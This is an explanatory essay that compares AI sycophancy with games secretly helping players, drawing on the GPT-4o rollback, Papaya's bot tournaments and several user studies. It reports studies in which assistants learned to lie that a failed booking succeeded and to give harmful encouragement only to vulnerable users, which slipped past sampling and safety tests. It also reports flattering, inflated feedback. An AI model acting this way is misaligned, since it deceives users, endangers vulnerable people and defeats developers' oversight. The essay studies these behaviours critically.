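OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of this kind of training going wrong in a released product. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

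OpenAI said each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually. The changes included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to how up to date its information was. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which the penalty for wrong answers represents in the worked example. Reducing the weight of that penalty, or adding a second reward that favours flattery, can change the total from negative to positive.

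OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but measuring that by return visits has different problems.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI has since said it would add such a test. The tests it did run had good results. The trial with users was a weak check on a model trained to earn users' approval, because it measured roughly what the training optimized. Only the testers who said the model felt slightly off were judging it by a different standard. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so readers cannot tell from its account how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

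### Learning which users to please

Experience-driven design deliberately treats players differently. Bug-Smasher gave quick and slow children different games, and the *Mario* generator built levels for individual players. An assistant trained on users' reactions can also learn that people differ in what they reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from users played by another AI model. The training used ratings of individual answers, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons between pairs, and was repeated over several rounds. Llama had already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all cases.

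In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

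Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and give them this encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good behaviour. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

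Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The users in these experiments were artificial, and the descriptions the chatbot read included details the researchers had written to show that some users were vulnerable. Real people give less obvious signs, and nobody knows how many would reward an assistant for harmful encouragement. The experiments still show that a model can learn to target a small group without anyone intending it, if the group's members are recognizable and reward different behaviour from other users.

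### Sycophancy before preference training

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of small models whose developers had published every version. They measured sycophancy after text prediction, training on example answers, and preference training. Using three tests on each family gave them nine comparisons.

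Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine models, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from examples, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation and failure to question the user's framing, scores rose from 41–53% to about 75–84% while the models learned from examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may matter more than people's preferences.

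*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so. But Yang and colleagues found that models often gave in even before further training. Models at that stage are hard to test because they often produce incoherent text instead of a conversation, and differences in how the two teams handled this may explain the disagreement.

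These results make it harder to blame sycophancy on preference training alone, but they do not rule out people's preferences as a cause. OpenAI's models imitate ideal answers written by people or by existing models. People may write the kind of answer they like to read, and an existing model may pass on habits from its own preference training. The small published models are also a poor guide to what happened with GPT-4o, because they did not have thumbs-up ratings from hundreds of millions of users.

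### Control over the result

Dill gave game developers a reason to avoid this whole approach. He thought designers should keep what he called authorial control, the ability to adjust the AI until it produces the experience they want. He warned that handing that control to a learning algorithm makes it "much more difficult to ensure that we get the results we want". In 2013 he noted that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI.

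Yannakakis and Togelius see the same change more favourably. In their framework, the designer makes the high-level decisions, such as what kind of content to generate and what experience to optimize, and doesn't have to make each level by hand. This works if the score captures what the designer meant. If it doesn't, the designer has to work out which of many learned preferences caused the problem. Dill's designer, who wrote the rules, can find and change the one that makes a guard behave stupidly.

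In Bug-Smasher, limits on what the program could change left the researchers with a good deal of control. If the network was wrong, a child played a slightly duller game for 90 seconds. Developers cannot restrict a general-purpose assistant to nine safe answers, so some researchers have tried to correct the reward model instead.

One approach is to find the pattern of internal activity that separates agreement with the user from disagreement, and remove it. *One Bias After Another* reports mixed results from testing this. The rate at which one reward model switched to the user's wrong answer fell from 50% to 36% on a broad test of knowledge but rose from 76% to 89% on grade-school mathematics.

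*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a human-readable reward model that adds up weighted scores for named qualities. The researchers fitted the weights to choices made by Google's Gemma model, guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. Assistants trained with the penalty were less likely to change their opinion of a text based on whether the user liked it, though even the strongest penalties did not eliminate this tendency.

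## Secret help that lets the player win

Bug-Smasher changed its settings during play to suit the child playing on the tiles. Commercial game designers have long made similar changes for players who are losing, usually without telling them. The player sees a close fight and credits the narrow win to their own skill.

### Attack waves and rubber bands

Dill tells a story about the original *Warcraft*, a 1994 strategy game, that he confirmed with Bob Fitch, the AI lead for the studio's strategy games. Players of such games normally have to save money and put up buildings before they can raise an army, but *Warcraft*'s computer opponent skipped these steps. It waited a fixed time, then kept creating soldiers just out of sight of the player's units until the player's defences were nearly overwhelmed. Then it stopped, and the player defeated the remaining attackers and won.

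Suppose one player's defences can withstand 20 attackers and another's can withstand 60. Under this procedure the first player faces almost 20, the second faces almost 60, and both barely survive. Dill points out that everyone gets an epic battle at the limit of their ability. But because everyone gets the same result, players learn almost nothing from winning about how well they played.

Racing games use a method called rubber-banding. Computer-driven cars speed up when they fall too far behind the player and slow down when the player falls behind them, as Soren Johnson describes in Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009).

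An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Let g be the player's lead in metres, negative if the player is behind, and let the rival car drive at

speed = 50 + 0.05g metres per second.

A player who averages 52 metres per second pulls ahead at first, but the rival speeds up as the gap grows. At 40 metres, the rival matches the player's speed and the gap stops growing. This rule keeps the race close, but a player slower than 50 metres per second still loses. The designer can let slower players win by replacing g with g − 30, which makes the rival aim for a spot 30 metres behind the player. The table gives the player's lead at the end of a five-minute race.

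| Player's average speed (m/s) | No rubber-banding | Rubber-banding | Rival aims to be 30 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | −600 m | −40 m | −10 m |
| 49 | −300 m | −20 m | +10 m |
| 50 | 0 m | 0 m | +30 m |
| 52 | +600 m | +40 m | +70 m |

Without rubber-banding, driving one metre per second faster gains a player 300 metres by the finish. Rubber-banding cuts that gain to 20 metres, so driving better still helps, but much less.

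### Hamlet and the risk of failure

Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes a game's difficulty during play based on how the player is doing. Rubber-banding is a crude form of it, because it reacts only to a gap that has already opened. In *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, Hunicke and Chapman describe Hamlet, a system that tries to predict and prevent trouble. They built it into *Half-Life*, a shooter in which the player collects health packs and ammunition while fighting through a series of enemies.

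Hamlet looks for players who are "flailing", which Hunicke and Chapman define as repeatedly edging towards a state in which the player no longer has the means to do what the game requires. It records how much damage the player takes from moment to moment, and works out the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. If each moment's damage is independent of the last, the total over the next t seconds roughly follows a bell curve with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. The chance that damage will exceed the player's current health, h, is then

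P = 1 − Φ((h − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

In one of Hunicke and Chapman's examples, a player reaches a fight against four enemies with 45% health. Suppose she has been losing 2 points of health a second on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Over the next 20 seconds she can expect to lose 40 points, and the formula gives her a 39% chance of losing more than the 45 she has. A health pack worth 25 points would cut this risk to about 5%. Making the enemies less accurate, so that she loses 1.5 points a second, would cut it to about 20% if the standard deviation stayed the same.

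The formula assumes that being hit once doesn't change the chance of being hit again, which is doubtful for a player trapped in a corner. Hunicke and Chapman call the estimate a crude indicator and say it works best for the near future.

Hamlet was designed to give two kinds of help. Reactive changes affect enemies already attacking the player, for example by weakening their shots. These work quickly, but the player may notice that an enemy has suddenly become weaker. Proactive changes affect things the player has not met yet, such as the type of enemy in the next room or the supplies it will carry. They are easier to hide, but their effects are harder to predict. Hamlet was also meant to assign each intervention a penalty, based on how often the player had died and how often the system had already stepped in, so that it would not help in the same way every time.

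The designer still decides how much danger the player should feel. Hamlet's Comfort Zone policy is designed to keep the player at about 50% health, with occasional swings to 25% or 75%. Under its Discomfort Zone policy, meant for experienced players, supplies are scarce and the player spends most of the game fighting back from 15% or 20% health.

Hunicke and Chapman had not yet tested Hamlet on a broad sample of players. They planned to monitor players' heart rates and would consider the system a success if it kept people alive longer without making the game less exciting. *Warcraft*'s attack waves would probably have met that standard too.

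Experiments with other games have had mixed results. Denisova (2015) secretly adjusted a game's timer to players' performance, and the players found the game more immersive. Robb and Zhang (2022) assigned 221 people to a game that adapted to their performance, one that stayed equally hard, or one that became harder regardless of how they did. People with the adaptive version performed better, but the three groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task that matches one's skill. A game that becomes easier for struggling players tends to raise their scores even if they play no better, so performance alone is weak evidence that the adjustment worked.

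### Why designers keep the help secret

Dill warns that help like *Warcraft*'s works only while the player doesn't know about it, because "nobody likes being patronized". Players enjoy a narrow victory partly because they believe they could have lost. A player who learns that the attackers always stop in time can no longer believe this. The discovery can also spoil earlier victories, since the player has to wonder which were real. Dill adds that the internet has made players much harder to fool than they were in 1994.

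Johnson sees the same problem in racing games, where players often notice rubber-banding. When they do, winning feels like less of an accomplishment and losing makes them suspicious. In the *Civilization* series, the computer gets discounts on units and buildings at the higher difficulty levels, but Johnson says these never annoyed players much because each discount was too small to notice from turn to turn. Players did object in the first game when a rival instantly received a Wonder, a prestigious building that the player might have spent many turns working towards.

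Players can also suspect cheating where there is none. In *Puzzle Quest*, the player and the computer take turns matching coloured pieces on a board, and new pieces fall in to replace the matched ones. Johnson estimates that three new pieces match by chance about 2% of the time. At that rate, someone who watches the computer clear 50 sets of three has a 64% chance of seeing it get at least one of these chance matches. Many players concluded that the computer was cheating, and the developers' repeated denials did not convince them.

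Johnson suggested that the developers should have considered cheating in the player's favour. The game could reserve lucky drops for the human and compensate by giving the computer stronger equipment and spells, which players could see and would accept as fair. This relies on players questioning their own good luck less than their opponent's. If Johnson is right, secret help is less likely to be discovered than secret harm, because players are best placed to notice it but have little reason to look.

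### Programs posing as human opponents

*Warcraft* players at least knew they were fighting a computer. Some companies that run mobile games played for cash have been accused of hiding even that. Players pay to enter a tournament of, say, solitaire, and the highest scores win prizes. To run these tournaments honestly, a company needs enough people of similar skill who want to play at about the same time, which is difficult for a new company.

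The Israeli company Papaya Gaming entered this market in 2019 and got around the problem by filling the other places in its tournaments with bots. A competitor's lawsuit, *Skillz v. Papaya*, revealed how the bots worked. According to the July 2026 ruling, quoted in the legal blog post *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026), Papaya's software assigned each bot a score without having it play, and the company gave it a username and profile so that it looked like a customer.

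Papaya used some bots to fill seats, so that it could start a tournament of 20 or more apparent players at any hour and a real player could quickly learn the result and pay to enter another. Other bots, which the ruling calls "tailored", determined who won. If a player had been losing, Papaya could set the bots' scores low enough to let the player win and encourage them to continue. It could also set the scores high enough to make a player lose.

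Papaya used tailored bots in more than 630 million tournaments between 2021 and 2024, roughly a quarter of the total. More than 7.3 million people, or about two-thirds of its human players, entered at least one tournament designed to let them win. Over half entered at least one designed to make them lose. A company that can secretly decide the outcome can use the same method to help or harm players, and they cannot tell which of their wins and losses were arranged.

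Papaya advertised its games as fair and skill-based, and said it had "no vested interest" in who won. When players complained about bots, the company, on its executives' instructions, denied using them. It advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers only about $2 billion. According to Skillz's account in GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*, most of the rest went unpaid because bots had "won" it.

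Papaya stopped using bots in late 2023, and its own expert testified that the number of tournaments then fell by only 20%. The judge took this as a sign that Papaya was still benefiting from the customers it had gained by deception. It may also mean that most players didn't need arranged wins to keep playing, although by then many had already received them.

A jury awarded Skillz $420 million for Papaya's false advertising in April 2026. In July, Judge Denise Cote ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in profits instead, and Papaya said it would appeal, as CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute* reports. She refused to ban the bots, because the case was about false advertising rather than the use of bots as such. She also refused to make Papaya show players a notice about its past conduct, partly because Skillz had not shown how many current players had seen the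 false advertising.

Skillz is still trying to collect from Papaya. In October a US bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts, except for certain routine payments (Mobilegamer.biz, *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US*, 2026). Skillz opposes the repayment plan that Papaya has proposed in Israel. At a hearing in Tel Aviv reported on November 17, the judge stressed the importance of keeping Papaya running and told Skillz to propose a concrete alternative (Shafir, *A Hen That Lays Golden Eggs*, *Globes*, 2026).

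The players stand to receive far less than Skillz. Papaya agreed to settle their class action for $15 million, with a final approval hearing scheduled for March 2026, according to *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots*.

A similar case against another company, AviaGames, has not reached trial. Players allege that it matched them with bots while claiming that their opponents were human, and that they wagered more than $1 billion in recent years. AviaGames tried to move the dispute into private arbitration but lost at every level. The US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in May 2026, which sent the case back to a federal court in California, according to Androvett's *SCOTUS Denies AviaGames Certiorari on Arbitration Issues*, a press release for the players' lawyers. Skillz won $42.9 million from AviaGames in 2024, but Law360's *Pandolfi et al v. AviaGames,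 Inc. et al* shows that this verdict was for patent infringement.

### What easy success does to learning

Players lose little if they overestimate their skill at *Warcraft*. Educational games are a better place to look for harm, because their players are supposed to learn a new skill.

In *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, Lomas, Patel and colleagues tested the common belief that people play longest when a game is moderately difficult. They used an online game in which players hit targets by estimating where numbers belong on a line, and made it easier or harder by changing features such as the size of the target and the time limit.

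The two experiments had about 10,000 and 70,000 players. The second tested 14,400 combinations of settings, with only about five players for each, so the researchers had to measure the effect of each setting across all the others. In almost every case, people played longer when the game was easier. Players learned most slowly in the versions that kept them playing longest.

Players can learn more in total from an easy version even if they learn more slowly. If they improve by one point per problem and solve 40, they gain more than players of a hard version who improve by two points per problem and give up after 15. The hard version might also drive away the weakest players, who need the practice most. But a designer who chose between versions by time played would pick the easy one whether or not it taught more.

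A follow-up, *Is difficulty overrated?*, randomly assigned a difficulty level to some of its 10,472 participants and let the others choose their own. Moderately difficult games most motivated the players who chose, while the easiest games most motivated those who had no choice. People who choose a harder game may differ from those who don't, so the choice itself may not explain the result.

These experiments compared easy games with hard ones, without secretly changing the outcome. Palmquist, Jaswal and Rutherford studied secret help in *Success inhibits preschoolers' ability to establish selective trust* (2016). Preschool children looked for hidden objects with the help of two adults, one of whom gave better clues. The researchers rigged the game for some of the children, so that these children found the object wherever they looked. When the children later needed help finding more objects,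 those who had played the normal game preferred the adult who had given better clues, while those who had played the rigged game showed no such preference.

*Failure is an essential part of learning*, a BOLD blog post about the study, concludes that success made the children less savvy learners who ignored important information. A less worrying possibility is that the rigged game left the children's judgement intact but removed the evidence they needed to tell good clues from bad ones. A child who follows a bad clue and still finds the object has evidence that the clue was good.

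Both explanations have much the same implication for a designer, which is that players cannot learn which methods or advisers to rely on if every attempt succeeds. Adults can learn this from real results, as participants did when they came to trust an unhelpful AI assistant less over four rounds of feedback. A short game with preschoolers can't show how long the effect lasts, or whether arranged successes would mislead adults as easily.

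### Inflated feedback on a user's work

The counterpart in conversational AI is inflated feedback, where an assistant praises a user's essay, program or business plan more than it deserves. The user doesn't see what the assistant would have written about a worse draft, so they cannot tell how much of the praise was earned. *Warcraft* players were in the same position, since they didn't see that a weaker player would also have won.

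Suppose half of all drafts are good. A candid reader praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so a draft the reader praises has an 80% chance of being good. A flattering assistant praises 95% of the good drafts and 75% of the bad ones, so a draft it praises has only a 56% chance of being good. Its criticism is still informative, because a draft it does not praise has only a 17% chance of being good. But to interpret either response, the user would need to know how freely the assistant praises drafts, and a single conversation does not reveal that.

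Sharma and colleagues also asked several assistants to comment on arguments, poems and math solutions, varying only what the user said about the text. The assistants were more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and less positive when users said they disliked it or had not written it. Since the text was the same each time, its quality could not explain the difference.

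The test compared each assistant's comments with those it made when the user gave no opinion, so it would miss an assistant that praised everyone's work equally. Detecting such inflation requires an independent grade for each piece of work, just as detecting *Warcraft*'s help would require comparing players of different skill. The assistants date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now.

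Inflated feedback could make the work worse by removing the reason to revise it. Naveed and Fain's email-writing study offers only slight support for this, since people with the soft-sycophantic assistant added fewer words but their emails were not significantly worse. On a longer project, a writer would have more chances to build on a weakness that nobody had pointed out.

It is reasonable for an assistant to be generous to beginners. Someone who gets a harsh review of a first short story may never write a second, and players in Lomas and colleagues' experiments practised longer when success came easily. The assistant can encourage beginners without misjudging their work, for instance by picking out the one scene that succeeds and explaining why the others don't. Hamlet's designers similarly wanted to support players without removing all negative feedback, so that people could still fail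 and try again.

Hamlet also changed the task, whereas inflated feedback changes only the user's opinion of how the task went. A player who receives a hidden health pack survives the fight, and nobody outside the game will grade the performance. Warm praise for a weak essay doesn't improve it, and the student will usually hand it to a teacher who had no part in the conversation.

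## Agreeing with mistaken beliefs and giving unearned credit

Players often have wrong ideas about how a game works, especially about chance. A designer can correct them or change the game to match their expectations. Sid Meier, the creator of *Civilization*, described making such changes in his 2010 keynote, *The Psychology of Game Design (Everything You Know Is Wrong)*. He argued that the player's psychology matters more to a game than accurate facts and formulas.

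### Odds that match expectations

In *Civilization Revolution*, players see the strength of both armies before a battle. An attacker with a strength of 1.5 has three-to-one odds against a defender with 0.5, so it should lose one battle in four. According to Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology*, testers expected to win every time, so Meier changed the calculation to let them win more often.

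Almost every player would have run into this problem under the original rule. The chance of winning four such battles in a row is 0.75⁴, or 32%, and the chance of winning ten is 6%.

Testers did not complain when they won as the weaker side, at odds of one to three. But every lucky win for one side is an unlucky defeat for the other, so players who accept lucky wins and reject unlucky defeats want a game that favours them. Suppose a player fights equal numbers of battles at three to one and at one to three. Under fair rules, the player would win 50% of them. A player who won every battle at three to one and a quarter of those at one to three would win 62.5%.

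Testers accepted some defeats at odds of two to one but expected to win at 20 to 10, which is the same ratio. Even at two to one, several defeats in a row frustrated them, and Meier worried that they would stop playing, so he made the result of a battle depend partly on earlier results.

Suppose a game displays odds of two to one in the player's favor but guarantees a win after every defeat. Let L be the share of battles the player loses in the long run. The player can lose only battles that don't follow a defeat, and loses a third of those, so L = (1 − L)/3, which gives L = 1/4. The player now wins three-quarters of the battles instead of two-thirds. The displayed odds are wrong, but players would probably find them easier to believe than if the game followed them.

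Rob Pardo of Blizzard described a similar change to the studio's game *World of Warcraft*, where players kill monsters to collect items. After a run of bad luck, players blamed the random number generator, so Blizzard's programmers made the chance of finding an item rise after each kill until it reached 100%. For example, if an item has a fixed one-in-five chance of appearing, players need five kills on average, but 11% of them get nothing from their first ten. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after each failure, the average is 5.3 kills and only 3% get nothing from ten. The change made the game match many people's belief that good luck is "due" after bad luck, which is false of fair dice.

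In another case, Blizzard changed only the presentation. To discourage very long sessions, a test version of the game gave players full experience points at first and half as many later. Testers hated it. Blizzard then called the first rate 200% and the second 100%, and doubled the points that players needed for each level. Testers progressed as fast as before, but they loved the new system because they saw the higher rate as a bonus.

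### Credit for success and blame for failure

Meier noticed that players explain good and bad results differently. TechRadar's *Civilization designer* quotes him saying that players gladly accept whatever they get and "feel it was their own clever play" that earned it. If something bad happens, they decide the game is broken or cheating. He therefore advised designers to be generous with rewards, especially in the first 15 minutes, and very careful with setbacks. In Game Developer's report of the keynote, he also says designers should want players to feel above average.

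Meier originally planned for every empire in *Civilization* to rise, collapse and then recover. Most players reloaded a save from just before the collapse and never saw the recovery, so he dropped the idea.

Players' habit of taking credit for wins makes secret help more effective. If Meier's change raised a player's wins from 75 to 90 in every 100 battles at three-to-one odds, the game would have arranged 15 of those wins. The screen wouldn't show which ones, and a player who believed in their own tactics would credit them for all 90.

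*Puzzle Quest* players thought the computer was cheating, although chance gave both sides the same number of lucky matches over time. In *Our Cheatin' Hearts*, his 2009 column on fairness, Johnson points out that players could not see the new pieces until they fell, so they had no way to rule out cheating. Players may also have thought of their own lucky matches as good play, and so remembered mainly the computer's.

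### Why the player is always right about fairness

Players made similar complaints about the computer opponents in the *Civilization* series. In the first game, these opponents declared war on any human player who was winning by 1900 AD. Players felt the computer was ganging up on them, although Johnson thought most of them would have readily attacked a human player who was in the lead. By *Civilization III*, the designers had made computer players ignore whether a rival was human when conducting diplomacy.

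*Civilization III* also let nations trade freely. A nation that could sell a technology to a rich neighbour for 300 gold would still gain by selling it for 40 to a poor neighbour that had no more, because the seller kept the technology. Good human players did this, so Johnson and his colleagues had the computer do it too. Computer players then traded so freely that they all reached about the same level of technology, and human players complained that they had formed a cartel. For *Civilization IV*, the designers restricted trade between computer players.

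Johnson concludes that designers should ask what the player experiences, not whether the computer is really playing fairly. On fairness, he writes, "the player is always right."

This is a reasonable position for a game designer. Players who complain about cheating may be wrong about how the program works, but they know how the game feels, and that is what the designer wants to improve. The designer also decides what is true in the game. There is no correct rate at which an imaginary army should beat one a third its size, so Meier could make his testers' expectation nearly true by changing a formula. Players accept some of this when they start a game. Meier spoke of an "unholy alliance" in which they suspend disbelief and the designer defies logic and mathematics to satisfy them.

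Players who plan around the displayed odds are still working with false information, even if the surprises are pleasant. Restricting trade takes a good tactic away from the computer, which, Johnson says, often has to cheat in games of this type just to compete with the player. He preferred to make balancing visible where possible.

An assistant cannot change the facts to suit the user. If a user believes that a plan with a 75% chance of success is certain to work, the chance is still 75% after the assistant agrees. If a user asks whether they treated a friend badly, the answer also matters to the friend.

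### How often assistants take the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They tested how often 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

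Cheng and colleagues tested models on three sets of material. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers picked posts where the forum had decided the writer was at fault, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

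One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins. The human reply was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's abstract gives the overall result as "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as 49 percent more likely. The difference is in percentage points, and 49 appears to be the average of differences of 48, 51 and 47 points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher, or 2.2 times as often. A 49% increase would have brought the models only to 58%. The researchers chose Reddit posts for which the human rate was zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated.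 Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reported that the models were twice as likely as people to endorse the user. That is about right for the advice requests, but the article applied it to the Reddit posts.

These rates also leave out most of the replies. The researchers counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. The October 2025 preprint includes the counts needed to calculate a rate over every reply to the advice requests.

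| Type of reply | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approved of the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly withheld approval | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral or only implicitly approving | 68% | 72% |

The models still approved about twice as often as people, but the gap is now 13 points instead of 48, and two models approved no more often than people did. The models differed more from people in how rarely they objected.

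The choice of human replies may exaggerate the difference. Most were the top-voted answers on Reddit, where the voters were onlookers, who may enjoy blunt criticism more than the person receiving it does. Professional columnists wrote the rest.

### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person who posted about it to be wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each sent eight messages about a conflict from their own lives to an approving or disapproving version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving version, on scales from 1 to 7.

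| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving reply, but in only 50% after an approving one. In the conversations about real conflicts, the approving version rarely suggested considering the other person's point of view, but people trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

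In the second experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person. They trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but approval affected both groups' judgement about equally. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to their judgement. However, *training* a model to be warm can change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion. Part of the increase with false beliefs therefore came from lower accuracy in general, and part from extra agreement.

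The main weakness of the *Science* experiments is that they lacked a neutral comparison. The researchers told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and moral, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and immoral. They did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the disapproving version condemned everyone, so some people may have had good reason to feel they were right.

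*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without taking a side. The paper's five studies had 3,075 participants, and one of the studies lasted three weeks. The sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but over time it made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

### Slanted advice that moderates decisions

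Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also shows how a sycophantic assistant affects decisions compared with having no assistant. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, some of which had a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

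The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, about a fifth. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the gap should have grown. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% had expected it to grow. On questions with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after using the chatbot.

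With the more sycophantic chatbot, whose arguments supported the user 77% of the time, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for a chatbot's slant towards their side. Suppose a user expects seven arguments out of ten to support their side regardless of the merits. If only six do, the advice is mild evidence against their side, even though most of it is favourable. An assistant that flatters more than the user expects would mislead them. In line with this, the chatbot brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often. But frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so this is weak evidence that they had learned to discount flattery.

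The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments, but this imbalance has not trended upward since 2024. According to Semafor, the data editor of the *Financial Times* has similarly argued that chatbots tend to move people towards mainstream opinion.

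These results are closer to those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem. In both studies, a more affirming AI left people closer to their original position than a less affirming one did. The studies differ in what they compare the affirming AI with and in what is at stake. Few people take much pride in a tentative opinion they formed two minutes ago about an investment puzzle, but admitting fault in a conflict with a friend can be painful. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

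### Failing to notice bias in one's own favour

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political opinions, which are often tied to people's identity. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views. Others talked to one that questioned their views, one with no special instructions, or one that chatted about cats and dogs. Later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models.

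The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes, and that the slanted ones changed them only in some cases. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own qualities, such as intelligence and empathy, making them more likely to feel "better than average". Meier wanted his players to feel this way, and he could achieve that by letting them win.

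People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although the researchers had biased both. Similarly, Meier's players credited their victories to skill and blamed their defeats on a faulty game. In both cases, people looked for a hidden cause only when they disliked the result.

Cheng and colleagues found only part of this pattern. When participants wrote about their conversation, 7% of those who talked to the approving AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving AI. People did not seem to notice the bias in their favour, but they did not single out the disapproving AI as biased either. This measure counts only people who happened to mention objectivity or bias.

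Trusting a source more because it agrees with you can be reasonable rather than vain. Suppose you are 80% sure of something, and a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. An expert would agree with you 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a guesser 50% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the chatbot is an expert from 50% to 60%, while disagreement lowers it to 34%.

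The calculation changes if the chatbot might also be a flatterer that always agrees. If all three types are equally likely at first, agreement leaves the chance that it is an expert at 33% and raises the chance that it is a flatterer from 33% to 45%. Agreement is then no reason to trust the chatbot more. People who overlook the possibility of flattery will trust it too much, even if they reason well about everything else.

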